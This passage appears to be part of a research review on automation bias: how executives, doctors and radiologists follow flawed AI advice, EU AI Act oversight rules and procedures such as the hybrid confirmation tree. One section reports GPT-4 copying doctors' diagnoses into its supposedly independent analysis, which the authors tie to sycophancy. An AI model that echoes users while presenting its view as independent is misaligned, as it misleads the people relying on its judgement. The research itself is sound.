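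Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest five reasons for the difference, three of which are about the executives who used ChatGPT. It may have encouraged them to assume that the past rise would continue. Its detailed, confident answers may have impressed them enough to outweigh their own judgement. Just having such a powerful tool may also have made them feel they knew more than they did.

The other two reasons involve things that colleagues provided and ChatGPT did not. A person looking at a steep price chart may feel something like a fear of heights, but a language model has no such feeling to pass on. People in a group also hear different views and don't want to look naive, so they tend to moderate extreme forecasts. All five reasons are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately.

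### Do language models expect trends to continue?

Independent evidence supports the first explanation. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the task from 1,283 past forecasting contests. In each contest, people had ranked ten shares by how well they expected them to do over the following week. GPT-4o ranked the same ten shares using their returns for the previous 12 weeks, without company names.

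GPT-4o favoured shares that had recently gone up, giving the latest weeks the most weight. Shares in these contests tended to reverse in the short term, so its rankings were negatively related to subsequent returns. The human participants made the same mistake, but recent losses influenced them more, while GPT-4o put more weight on recent gains. It would therefore probably be more optimistic than people about a share that has been rising as fast as Nvidia's.

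The bias was hard to remove. GPT-4o still predicted that trends would continue when the researchers gave it simulated returns that tended to reverse, and when they showed it price charts instead of numbers. They also tried asking it to reason step by step, to use a statistical model and to avoid known biases. The most effective prompt asked it to first reflect on the main lessons of a well-known paper about the bias, but this reduced the effect by only about 30%. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Clifton Green, notes that the models showed these biases although they demonstrably "knew" the relevant research. A team is therefore unlikely to remove much of the bias by telling its assistant to be objective.

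Asking several models would not have helped much either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's forecasts for the whole American stock market had a correlation of 0.74 with GPT-4o's, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's had a correlation of 0.67 with GPT-4o's (1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly). Chen and colleagues found that all three models expected recent trends to continue.

In a separate test, the researchers gave GPT-4o ten years of monthly returns for each of 500 randomly chosen cases and asked for a forecast of the next month. Its average forecast was a gain of 2.0%, but the shares had gained 1.38% a month in the past and went on to gain 1.12%. They also asked for a low and a high estimate that should contain the result 80% of the time. GPT-4o's range contained it 69% of the time, compared with 78% for a simple range taken from the historical data.

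Most of the misses were large gains that exceeded GPT-4o's high estimate, so it was too cautious about the best months, though too optimistic about the typical one. People can be much worse at giving ranges that contain the actual return. In earlier research that Markus' Academy cites, senior executives' ranges did so only 36% of the time. Even if ChatGPT made the executives in the Nvidia experiment more overconfident, they would probably have been poorly calibrated without it.

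The link between the two studies is only suggestive. Chen and colleagues gave the model numbers and charts without names, whereas the executives asked about a famous company in their own words. The executives' ChatGPT model had no live market data, so any trend it extended may have been an old one. Chen and colleagues also describe the wider evidence on forecasting returns with language models as mixed, and they cite several studies in which GPT models successfully predicted daily returns from news headlines.

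### One share, one month

The Nvidia experiment had about 300 participants but only one outcome to judge them by. Suppose, using invented prices, that both groups started with an average forecast of $130. After consulting, the ChatGPT group would have averaged about $135 and the discussion group about $128. If the price a month later was $120, the ChatGPT group's error would have grown from $10 to $15, and the discussion group's would have shrunk to $8. If the price was $140, the same revisions would have reduced the ChatGPT group's error to $5 and increased the discussion group's to $12, and the study would have reached the opposite conclusion.

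The finding about accuracy could therefore be due to how Nvidia's price happened to move that month. The finding that ChatGPT raised forecasts and discussion lowered them is more reliable because it does not depend on how the price moved, though it may still be specific to Nvidia. To learn whether ChatGPT generally makes forecasts less accurate, researchers would need to test forecasts for many shares over many months, including some shares that had been falling.

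The comparison also changes two things at once, since the first group used ChatGPT alone and the second talked to other people without AI. Some of the difference between the groups may come from the benefits of discussion. A third group that reconsidered its answers alone, without ChatGPT, would have shown how much of the change was due to ChatGPT.

Both sets of results also come from models that are now old, but this affects them differently. In the puzzle experiments, the researchers decided when the chatbot would be wrong, so the results show how people respond to its errors. A newer model would make such errors less often, which might lead people to trust it more, rightly, or to become less alert. The Nvidia result depends on the advice that one version of ChatGPT gave, and an assistant that can look up current prices and news might give quite different advice.

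According to Çelebi, the study recommends using an AI for a preliminary assessment and then having a team debate it. That may be good advice, but no group in the experiment did both. Shaw recommends the opposite order in the interview with Dolan, saying that people who want to protect their judgement should form their own answer first and then use the AI to challenge it. The executives did start with their own forecasts, but those who then consulted ChatGPT still ended up further from the actual price.

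## Trained doctors given faulty advice: two trials in Pakistan

Payment and instant feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject a chatbot's errors, but employers are more likely to offer training. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences, and colleagues tested doctors in Pakistan who had already taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Errors in ChatGPT's advice still made their diagnoses considerably worse. In the team's second trial, doctors who saw a warning signal with each piece of advice did better than those who didn't.

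### Six cases, three with planted errors

The first trial ran from June to August 2025. Qazi and colleagues reported it in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and then in the journal NEJM AI in 2026. The 44 doctors had completed training that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could read or ignore a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o on each case, and could also use conventional reference sources.

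Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

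Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received, scoring both the reasoning and the final diagnosis. Under the scheme registered in *Trust or Verify* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), participants named three possible diagnoses for each case and listed the findings for and against each one. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Partly correct answers earned partial credit, and the total was converted to a percentage.

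| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | -14.0 points (-19.7 to -8.3) |
| Top diagnosis only | 90.5% | 76.1% | -18.3 points (-26.6 to -10.0) |

These are the preprint's figures. The differences come from a statistical model, so they do not equal the simple gap between the two averages.

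The averages cover all six cases, including the three without planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the group given faulty advice lost about 28 points on the flawed cases. If doctors who never opened the advice also lost nothing, the 70% who did open it lost about 40 points. These are rough estimates, but the spread of the scores fits them. The standard deviation was 30.5 points in the group given faulty advice and 19.7 in the other, as expected if doctors did well on some cases and badly on others.

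ChatGPT-4o by itself would probably make errors in far fewer than half of such cases, since doctors who saw its unaltered advice scored about 90% for their top diagnosis. If a flawed recommendation lowers the score by 28 points and one recommendation in ten is flawed, the average loss is less than 3 points, but the harm falls entirely on the patients whose doctors received flawed advice.

### Did the training fail?

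All 44 doctors had taken the course, so the trial had no untrained group for comparison. In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial therefore cannot show whether training is effective. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points or, say, 25. The trial does show that considerable over-reliance remained after 20 hours of training, including practice in evaluating AI output.

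An earlier trial by the same team suggests why the doctors might have trusted ChatGPT. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 58 doctors, all with AI training. Those who could consult GPT-4o averaged 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The adjusted gain was 27.5 points (confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so on average those doctors would have done better by copying its answers.

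Copying the AI every time would still have made some results worse, since LUMS reports that the doctors outperformed it in 31% of cases. Qazi says these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. Like the panel member in the invented screening example, the doctors had to judge when to believe the AI.

Doctors in the later trial averaged 73% even though ChatGPT's advice contained errors in half of the cases, while doctors without AI scored 43% in the earlier trial. The cases and the marking may have differed, so this doesn't prove that flawed advice was better than none. The later trial also provides no evidence that flawed advice was worse than none, because it compared bad advice with good advice and had no group working without ChatGPT.

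Training may help doctors use good advice more than it helps them reject bad advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, access to GPT-4 raised doctors' median score only from 74% to 76%, which could be due to chance. That trial did not test training. Training might explain why doctors in Pakistan improved more, but they also started from a much lower score and had more room to improve.

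### A traffic light for each case

The team's second trial tested a remedy applied while the doctor is reading the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw a "nudge", a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to choose. This time, both groups received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

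The nudge had two parts. When doctors opened the recommendation, they first saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical test questions, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Below that, they saw a signal for the case at hand, made up of a percentage and a red, orange or green light.

The researchers produced the signal by asking three models from different companies how confident they were in the recommendation and averaging the ratings. The registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, lists the models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if the average was 100%, and orange for anything between. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 100%, 95% and 60% would average 85% and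 give a red light, so one low rating could outweigh two high ones. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 95% would give orange. Even a green light came with a standard warning about AI errors.

Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The effect is probably real but could be anywhere from trivial to large.

That result is an average over all six cases, so it doesn't show how the nudge affected scores on right and wrong advice separately. If the nudge made no difference where the advice was right, it raised scores on the flawed cases by about 15 points. It could also have raised them by 20 points while lowering scores on the other cases by 5, because an orange light made some doctors doubt good advice. The overall gain would be almost the same, but the nudge would have replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance. A hospital would want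 to know which of these happened, since most of the advice it receives will be right.

It is also hard to tell how much of the loss the nudge recovered, because no group in this trial received error-free advice. The 7.6-point gain is slightly more than half of the 14-point loss in the first trial, but "about half" is a guess. The confidence interval alone runs from a tenth of that loss to nearly all of it, and the two trials used different models and marked the answers differently. The best choice of top diagnosis earned 2 points in the first trial's registered scheme but 18 in the second's, according to a copy of the registration on Syfrah (2026).

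Doctors received both parts of the nudge together, so the trial can't show which one helped. It may well have been the signal, because a doctor who knows that ChatGPT is right 90% of the time still doesn't know which answers are wrong, whereas a red light shows her which ones to check. Checking those is also much less work than being suspicious of every answer.

The signal may work less well outside the trial. The researchers had altered the flawed recommendations, and a model can probably spot an error someone else inserted more easily than one it would have made itself. GPT-5.1 was also rating its own advice. Models from different companies can share mistakes too, as Chen and colleagues found when three of them predicted that share prices would keep rising. A mistake that all three models shared would produce a green light, and a doctor who had learned to trust the lights might then check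 less carefully than if she had seen no light.

### Radiologists at three levels of experience

In 2023, before chatbots were common in medicine, Dratsch and colleagues tested whether years of practice in the job might protect against faulty advice if a course on AI does not. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed that a new AI system was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

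| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. A manager who looked only at cases with right suggestions could not tell which of these radiologists could catch an error.

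The size of the drop is not a reliable estimate for ordinary screening. An error rate of 30% is much higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings. The figures also compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done unaided. Some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been hard to rate anyway.

Limited newer evidence with language models points the same way. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists and written breast-imaging cases. The more senior trainees had about one-tenth the odds of automation bias that the juniors had, but with so few people, the true difference could be much smaller.

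An AI can also mislead by leaving something out. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. These experienced readers evidently took the absence of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer. A chatbot's list of possible diagnoses may have the same effect when it omits the right one, and the doctor then has no false statement to catch.

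In another experiment in the same review, doctors received identical wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. It reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label. Teaching people to distrust AI in particular may therefore miss part of the problem, which is how people treat any confident advice when they are unsure.

### Does it help to see the reasoning?

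A chatbot can explain its answer, which the simulated system in the mammography experiment could not. Whether this protects the reader seems to depend on the form of the explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases with scans and asked them to write down a diagnosis for each. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, including its errors, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

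| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working without AI | How often their answer matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (-1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (-4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. Only the group shown step-by-step reasoning did clearly better than the radiologists without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

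The table offers little support for that conclusion. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) as with a bare diagnosis and a faulty explanation (30.6%). GPT-4 was also right more often in the reasoning format, because asking a model to reason in steps can improve its answer. The researchers adjusted for this statistically and still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning. But when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the advantage was no longer significant. They note that this comparison excludes the cases where the format could make the most difference. With only four wrong diagnoses in the reasoning format, the experiment could hardly settle how well people catch errors.

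When the first diagnosis on the ranked list of five was wrong, most of the radiologists still gave it as their answer. This is the more surprising result, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't fix on one too early, and a list should encourage this. GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each format, so the list group may have faced harder ones, and some radiologists would have made the same mistake unaided. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that asking an assistant for a ranked shortlist will keep the user open to alternatives.

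In an earlier experiment, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased AI, and adding explanations did little to help. The clinicians were 61.7% accurate without explanations and 63.9% accurate with them, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

### What European law will require

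The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias in Article 14, which deals with human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Under paragraph 4(b), suppliers must provide these systems in a way that helps the people overseeing them stay aware that they may trust the output automatically or too much (European Commission, *Article 14*). The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and in particular to systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions.

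The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses. Software that an employer buys to screen applicants would normally be covered, as would most medical devices that contain AI. A general chatbot that a doctor or panel member opens on their own initiative probably would not, because the classification depends largely on the supplier's intended use. Participants in both Pakistani trials were using advice from general chatbots of this kind.

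None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and moved the date to 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms the new date. For AI built into regulated products, including most medical devices with AI, Sánchez gives the new date as 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The amendment did not change the wording on automation bias.

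Awareness of the risk may not be enough. The doctors in the first trial had spent 20 hours learning about language models, including how to evaluate their output, and were probably more aware of the risk than most overseers will ever be, but they still lost 14 points. A supplier that met its duty with a paragraph in the manual would be relying on a weaker measure than this training, which already fell short. Overseers also need enough skill to recognise errors, and that skill may fade with long use of AI.

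The article does require more than awareness. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. And a supplier has better ways to keep people aware than a manual. A signal beside each recommendation, like the one in the second trial, would fit the article's wording well because it reminds the overseer of the risk at the moment of deciding. But the law does not require anything so specific, and the evidence for such signals so far is one trial with a wide confidence interval.

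*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds two further weaknesses. The duty falls mainly on the supplier, but automation bias also depends on the setting in which people use the system, including an employer's deadlines and staffing, which the supplier does not control. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a warning exists but not whether anyone had it in mind.

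Careful and careless staff can overrule the system equally often, so the override rate, which Sánchez proposes studying, has the same weakness as the agreement rate in the screening example. To tell the two groups apart, an employer would need some cases where it already knew the advice was wrong, as the researchers in Lahore did.

Article 14 has a more concrete rule for identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, although EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. An inspector could check whether two people had verified the match, but the rule would protect against over-reliance only if each of them examined the evidence, rather than the second simply confirming what the system and the first person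 had agreed on.

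## Judging separately before comparing: diagnosis by doctors and AI

When a rule requires two people to verify a match, the second can catch the first one's mistakes only if their errors differ. Suppose two doctors answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely, both are wrong in only 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2). When they agree, they are right 94% of the time. But if they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every case and are still right only 80% of the time, so the second doctor's agreement raises confidence without improving accuracy.

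The same arithmetic applies when the second judge is an AI. The trials with planted errors showed that a doctor who reads the AI's diagnosis before forming her own tends to repeat some of its mistakes. Her agreement is then weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right. Researchers have tested two remedies. In the first, the doctor and the AI diagnose the case separately before comparing answers. In the second, neither advises the other, and a fixed rule combines their separate answers.

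### GPT-4 did better without the doctors

Much of this work responds to a disappointing trial that Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023, 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference of 2 points could be due to chance (confidence interval -4 to 8).

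GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. It scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it, although the interval is wide (2 to 30 points) because the researchers ran it only three times. All 22 doctors whose transcripts survived had used the chatbot. Goh and colleagues thought prompting might explain the gap. They had refined their own prompt over several rounds, while the doctors wrote theirs during the test, and only 8 of the 50 used such tools every week.

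Later evidence is more favourable. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews from 2026 in which doctors using a language model did better on average than doctors alone. The gain varied with the model and the type of case, and the reviews found a substantial risk of bias in the underlying studies.

### The AI's opinion before or after the doctor's

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether a structured procedure would help doctors more than open access to a chatbot had. They gave GPT-4 long instructions for working through a case with a doctor. Seventy American doctors then used it on the same six cases as in the earlier trial, in one of two randomly assigned orders.

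In the AI-first order, 27 doctors pasted the case into the AI and read its analysis before writing their own answers. The AI ranked five possible diagnoses and suggested seven next steps, such as tests. In the AI-second order, 43 doctors first answered using their usual sources. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the AI's analysis, and had to either keep or revise their answers.

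The AI also produced a synthesis of the two opinions, which listed each diagnosis, showed whether the doctor, the AI or both had proposed it, and gave a short critique with the evidence for and against. Doctors in the AI-second order saw the synthesis straight after the AI's analysis, while those in the AI-first order could choose to see it. All could question the AI before submitting a final answer.

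| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional sources | 75% |
| Doctors, AI second | 82% |
| Doctors, AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors scored higher in both orders than with conventional sources, by 9.9 points in the AI-first order (confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and 6.8 points in the AI-second order (4.0 to 9.6). The main benefit was fewer very poor answers. Neither group outscored the AI alone, so there was augmentation without synergy. The gaps between the AI and the two groups of doctors were not statistically significant, but the AI's score comes from only 30 answers. The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be its median score of 89.5%.

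The 75% is the average of the answers that the AI-second doctors gave before they saw the AI's, not a result from a separate group. Some of the AI-second doctors' 7-point gain may therefore come from looking at the case a second time, which might have helped even without an AI.

The order made no significant difference to the overall score. AI-first doctors scored 3 points higher, but the confidence interval runs from -1.7 to 7.6, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most directly affect a patient, AI-first doctors scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This was one of several secondary comparisons, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

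Because the AI-second doctors recorded a first answer, the trial shows how often the AI's opinion made their answers worse. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of their 146 cases and fell in 12. Eleven of those 12 fell by only one point out of four, but the scores don't measure how much the change would have harmed a real patient.

Everett and colleagues credit the gains to the procedure rather than a better model, since both the AI alone and the doctors alone scored about the same as in the earlier trial. This is plausible, but no group in the new trial used ordinary ChatGPT. More of the doctors also used such tools at least weekly (39%, compared with 16% in the earlier trial), so practice could explain part of the improvement.

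### Was the AI's opinion independent?

When the AI answers second, it can't influence the doctor's first answer, but that answer can influence the AI. GPT-4 was instructed to analyse the case itself before considering what the doctor had written. While running the sessions, one of the researchers noticed transcripts in which it seemed not to have done so.

The team then drew 29 cases from each order and compared the AI's supposedly independent lists with the diagnoses that doctors had written before seeing those lists. The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received the doctor's answers, but in only 3% when it had received no doctor's answers. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

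The sample was small and covered only two of the six cases, but borrowing is the obvious explanation for such a large difference. Everett and colleagues link this borrowing to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The comparison does not show whether the AI became less accurate, because its list of five had room for all of the doctor's diagnoses and two others. But it does make the synthesis less trustworthy, because a diagnosis labelled as coming from both the doctor and the AI looks as if each reached it independently, when the AI may only have repeated what it had read.

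Telling a model to disregard an opinion evidently works less well than withholding it. A doctor can paste only the case into a new conversation, save the reply, and compare it with their own answer afterwards. Some doctors in the trial did part of this by mistake when they left out their own answers. A hiring panel could likewise ask an assistant to assess the candidates before telling it which one the panel favours. This is harder with a shared assistant that can read the channel where the panel has already discussed them.

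### Doctors who answer first can still converge on the AI

Recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's does not keep a doctor's final diagnosis independent of it. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, compared serial use, in which doctors make a diagnosis and then review the AI's, with concurrent use, in which they have the AI's output from the start. Their system, PULSE, combines a language model trained on medical text with a search of published research. The test used 82 difficult cases of rare hormonal and related disorders.

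On its own, PULSE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for junior specialists working without it and 66% for one senior specialist. Five junior specialists who used it serially reached between 48% and 56%. Among doctors who used it concurrently, three other junior specialists reached between 45% and 60%, and three less experienced doctors reached between 49% and 62%. Accuracy was therefore similar with serial and concurrent use.

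The doctors who had answered first ended up with results closer to the AI's. The correlation between their results and PULSE's ranged from 0.72 to 0.88, where 1 means being right and wrong on exactly the same cases. In concurrent use, it ranged from 0.29 to 0.75. Huang and colleagues think that an AI opinion strongly influences doctors when it arrives late. Following PULSE mostly helped the doctors who had answered first, since it was much more accurate than they were, but none of the five outperformed it. The most accurate doctor in concurrent use outperformed it by four cases out of 82.

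Only a few doctors took part, and different doctors used each order, so individual habits could explain much of the contrast. The finding is still a reason for caution about the common advice to answer first and consult the AI afterwards, because the revised answer may not be independent evidence. A team that wants two separate judgements has to use the first answer, which is independent, before anyone revises it.

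### The hybrid confirmation tree

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a simple procedure for judging separately before comparing. A person and an AI each decide a yes-or-no case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and her answer is final. Either way, at least one person has chosen the final answer.

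Suppose people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and all errors are independent. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

| First person | AI | Cases | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 560 | 560 |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 98 |
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 168 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 60 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** | **826** |

The person and the AI disagree in 380 cases, and the second person gets 70% of those right. Expressed as a probability, the accuracy is 0.56 + 0.38 × 0.70 = 0.826. In general, if people are right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, the accuracy is *pq* + *p*[*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)].

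The tree is right 82.6% of the time, more often than the AI (80%), a single person (70%) or a majority vote of three people (78.4%). It also uses fewer people than the vote, with an average of 1.38 per case. The vote would take an average of 2.42, even if the third person voted only to break a tie.

The tree is more accurate than the AI alone only if the AI is not too accurate. The tree's answer differs from the AI's only when both people disagree with the AI. When two people who are each right 70% of the time agree, they are right about 84% of the time. If the AI is more accurate than that, letting them overrule it makes the tree less accurate than the AI alone. For people who are right 80% of the time, the limit is 94%. A team whose assistant is much more accurate than its members would gain accountability from the tree but lose accuracy.

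### When errors overlap

Errors are rarely independent in practice. Some cases are hard for everyone, and people with the same training tend to miss the same things. Berger and colleagues model this by having one judge sometimes copy another's answer and otherwise answer independently. The next table applies their model to the same example, with the AI's overall accuracy still at 80% and each person's at 70%.

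| Overlap in errors | Cases that need a second person | Accuracy of the tree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 82.6% |
| Second person copies the first in half of cases | 38% | 76.3% |
| AI copies the first person in 30% of cases | 25% | 80.1% |
| Both | 25% | 75.0% |

If the two people make similar mistakes, the second is a poor tiebreaker because she often repeats the error that caused the disagreement. If the AI's mistakes resemble the first person's, the harm is harder to see. The AI and the first person disagree less often, which saves work and looks like an improvement, but the number of cases they both get wrong rises from 60 to 123 in 1,000, and no second person sees those cases. "Copying" in this model means any cause of similar answers, including shared training or a misleading document that both have read.

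Shared errors can substantially reduce the benefit of combining people's judgments. In a cancer diagnosis experiment reported in *Tool and Trainer* (2025), people working without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Combining their answers by majority vote raised accuracy to 70.5%, but it would have reached 75.6% if their errors had been independent. A measure of shared errors fell from 47 to 26 when people had an AI's help during the task, probably because the AI corrected mistakes that most participants would have made, leaving errors that varied more from person to person. This complicates the case against early advice, because advice can make people's errors less like one another's even as it makes them more like the AI's.

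Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasts, one on deepfake videos and one on whether defendants would be rearrested. In all six, it was more accurate than a majority vote of three people. The gain ranged from 2.3 points for rearrest to 10.4 points for skin cancer in images taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. The tree also needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions.

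But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets. In five of them, people's errors were more like other people's than like the AI's, as in the second row of the table. The tree is therefore a way to get better decisions than people make by themselves when law, ethics or public trust requires a person to approve each one.

When two people and an AI decide by majority vote, the team can choose which kind of error to avoid. Many AI systems give a probability, and the team can set the cutoff above which it counts as a "yes". If the cutoff for cancer is very low, the AI always answers "yes", so the final answer is "no" only if both people answer "no". If it is very high, the AI always answers "no", and the final answer is "yes" only if both people answer "yes". A hospital that worries more about accepting forged medical licences than about rejecting genuine ones could set a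 low cutoff for suspicion and accept the extra checking.

### Is a tiebreaker better than advice?

A majority vote of three people is expensive, and few teams use it. More often, teams show one person the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with this practice in ten datasets containing almost 42,000 human judgements. The participants included dermatologists, doctors who perform colonoscopies, and people recruited online to assess news headlines or reviews.

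The tree was more accurate in all ten, by an average of 4.5 points (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3), although the difference was negligible in one dataset, on beer reviews. The overall gain came from the third of cases in which a person's own judgement differed from the AI's.

| When the first judgement and the AI disagree | Advised person right at the end | Tiebreaker right |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 34% | 71% |
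| AI wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who saw advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. Tiebreakers had no earlier answer to defend, so they accepted far more of the AI's corrections, though they didn't know the corrections came from the AI. They also repeated many more of its mistakes, probably because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. Since the AI was right in 77% of all cases, the corrections outweighed the mistakes. At these rates, in the example with 70% and 80% accuracy, one person with advice would be right about 75% of the time and the tree 80%.

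The tree's gain over AI advice depends on people under-relying on that advice, as they did with most of these systems, which were classifiers that gave a label or a probability. Shaw and Nave's participants, by contrast, adopted about four out of five wrong answers from a chatbot they had chosen to consult. People who accept nearly everything will be about as accurate as the AI, and according to the model in *Beyond AI advice*, this can beat the tree if the AI is much more accurate than people. Before expecting the same gain, a team would need to know whether its members tend to rely on the AI too little or too much.

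The tree also fails when people cannot do the task. In the hotel-review data, people were right 51% of the time without help, so the tiebreaker was little better than chance. Seven conditions there gave participants explanations or other extra information, and the tree did worse than advice in three of them. It never did clearly worse in the other nine conditions with explanations, which involved skin cancer and reviews of other kinds.

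The tree requires a second judgement in 20% to 49% of cases, and its accuracy depends on who gives it. When one of the best performers broke the ties, the weakest performers' cases were judged 17 points more accurately than if they had received advice. When one of the weakest performers broke the ties, the tree did slightly worse than advice. A department could therefore have junior staff judge every case first and keep its most experienced person for the disagreements.

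In both papers, the researchers built the trees by computer from judgements that people had made separately in earlier studies, so nobody knowingly acted as a tiebreaker. A real tiebreaker would know that the case was in dispute, which might make her more careful or tempt her to guess what the AI had said. She would also need to judge the case before seeing either answer, because otherwise those answers would serve as advice.

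### Mixed groups of doctors and language models

A tree works when there are two options, but a diagnosis may be any of thousands. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for such open questions, developed at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. The researchers used 40,762 lists of diagnoses that doctors had submitted for 2,133 written cases on an online platform. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each gave five ranked diagnoses for the same cases.

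The researchers first had to recognise when two answers meant the same thing, since one doctor may write "heart attack" and another "myocardial infarction". Software matched each answer to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical terms. Each diagnosis then earned one point if it was ranked first, half a point if second, a third of a point if third, and so on. Points from more accurate sources counted for more. Each model had its own weight, but the doctors all shared one because many of them had diagnosed only a few cases.

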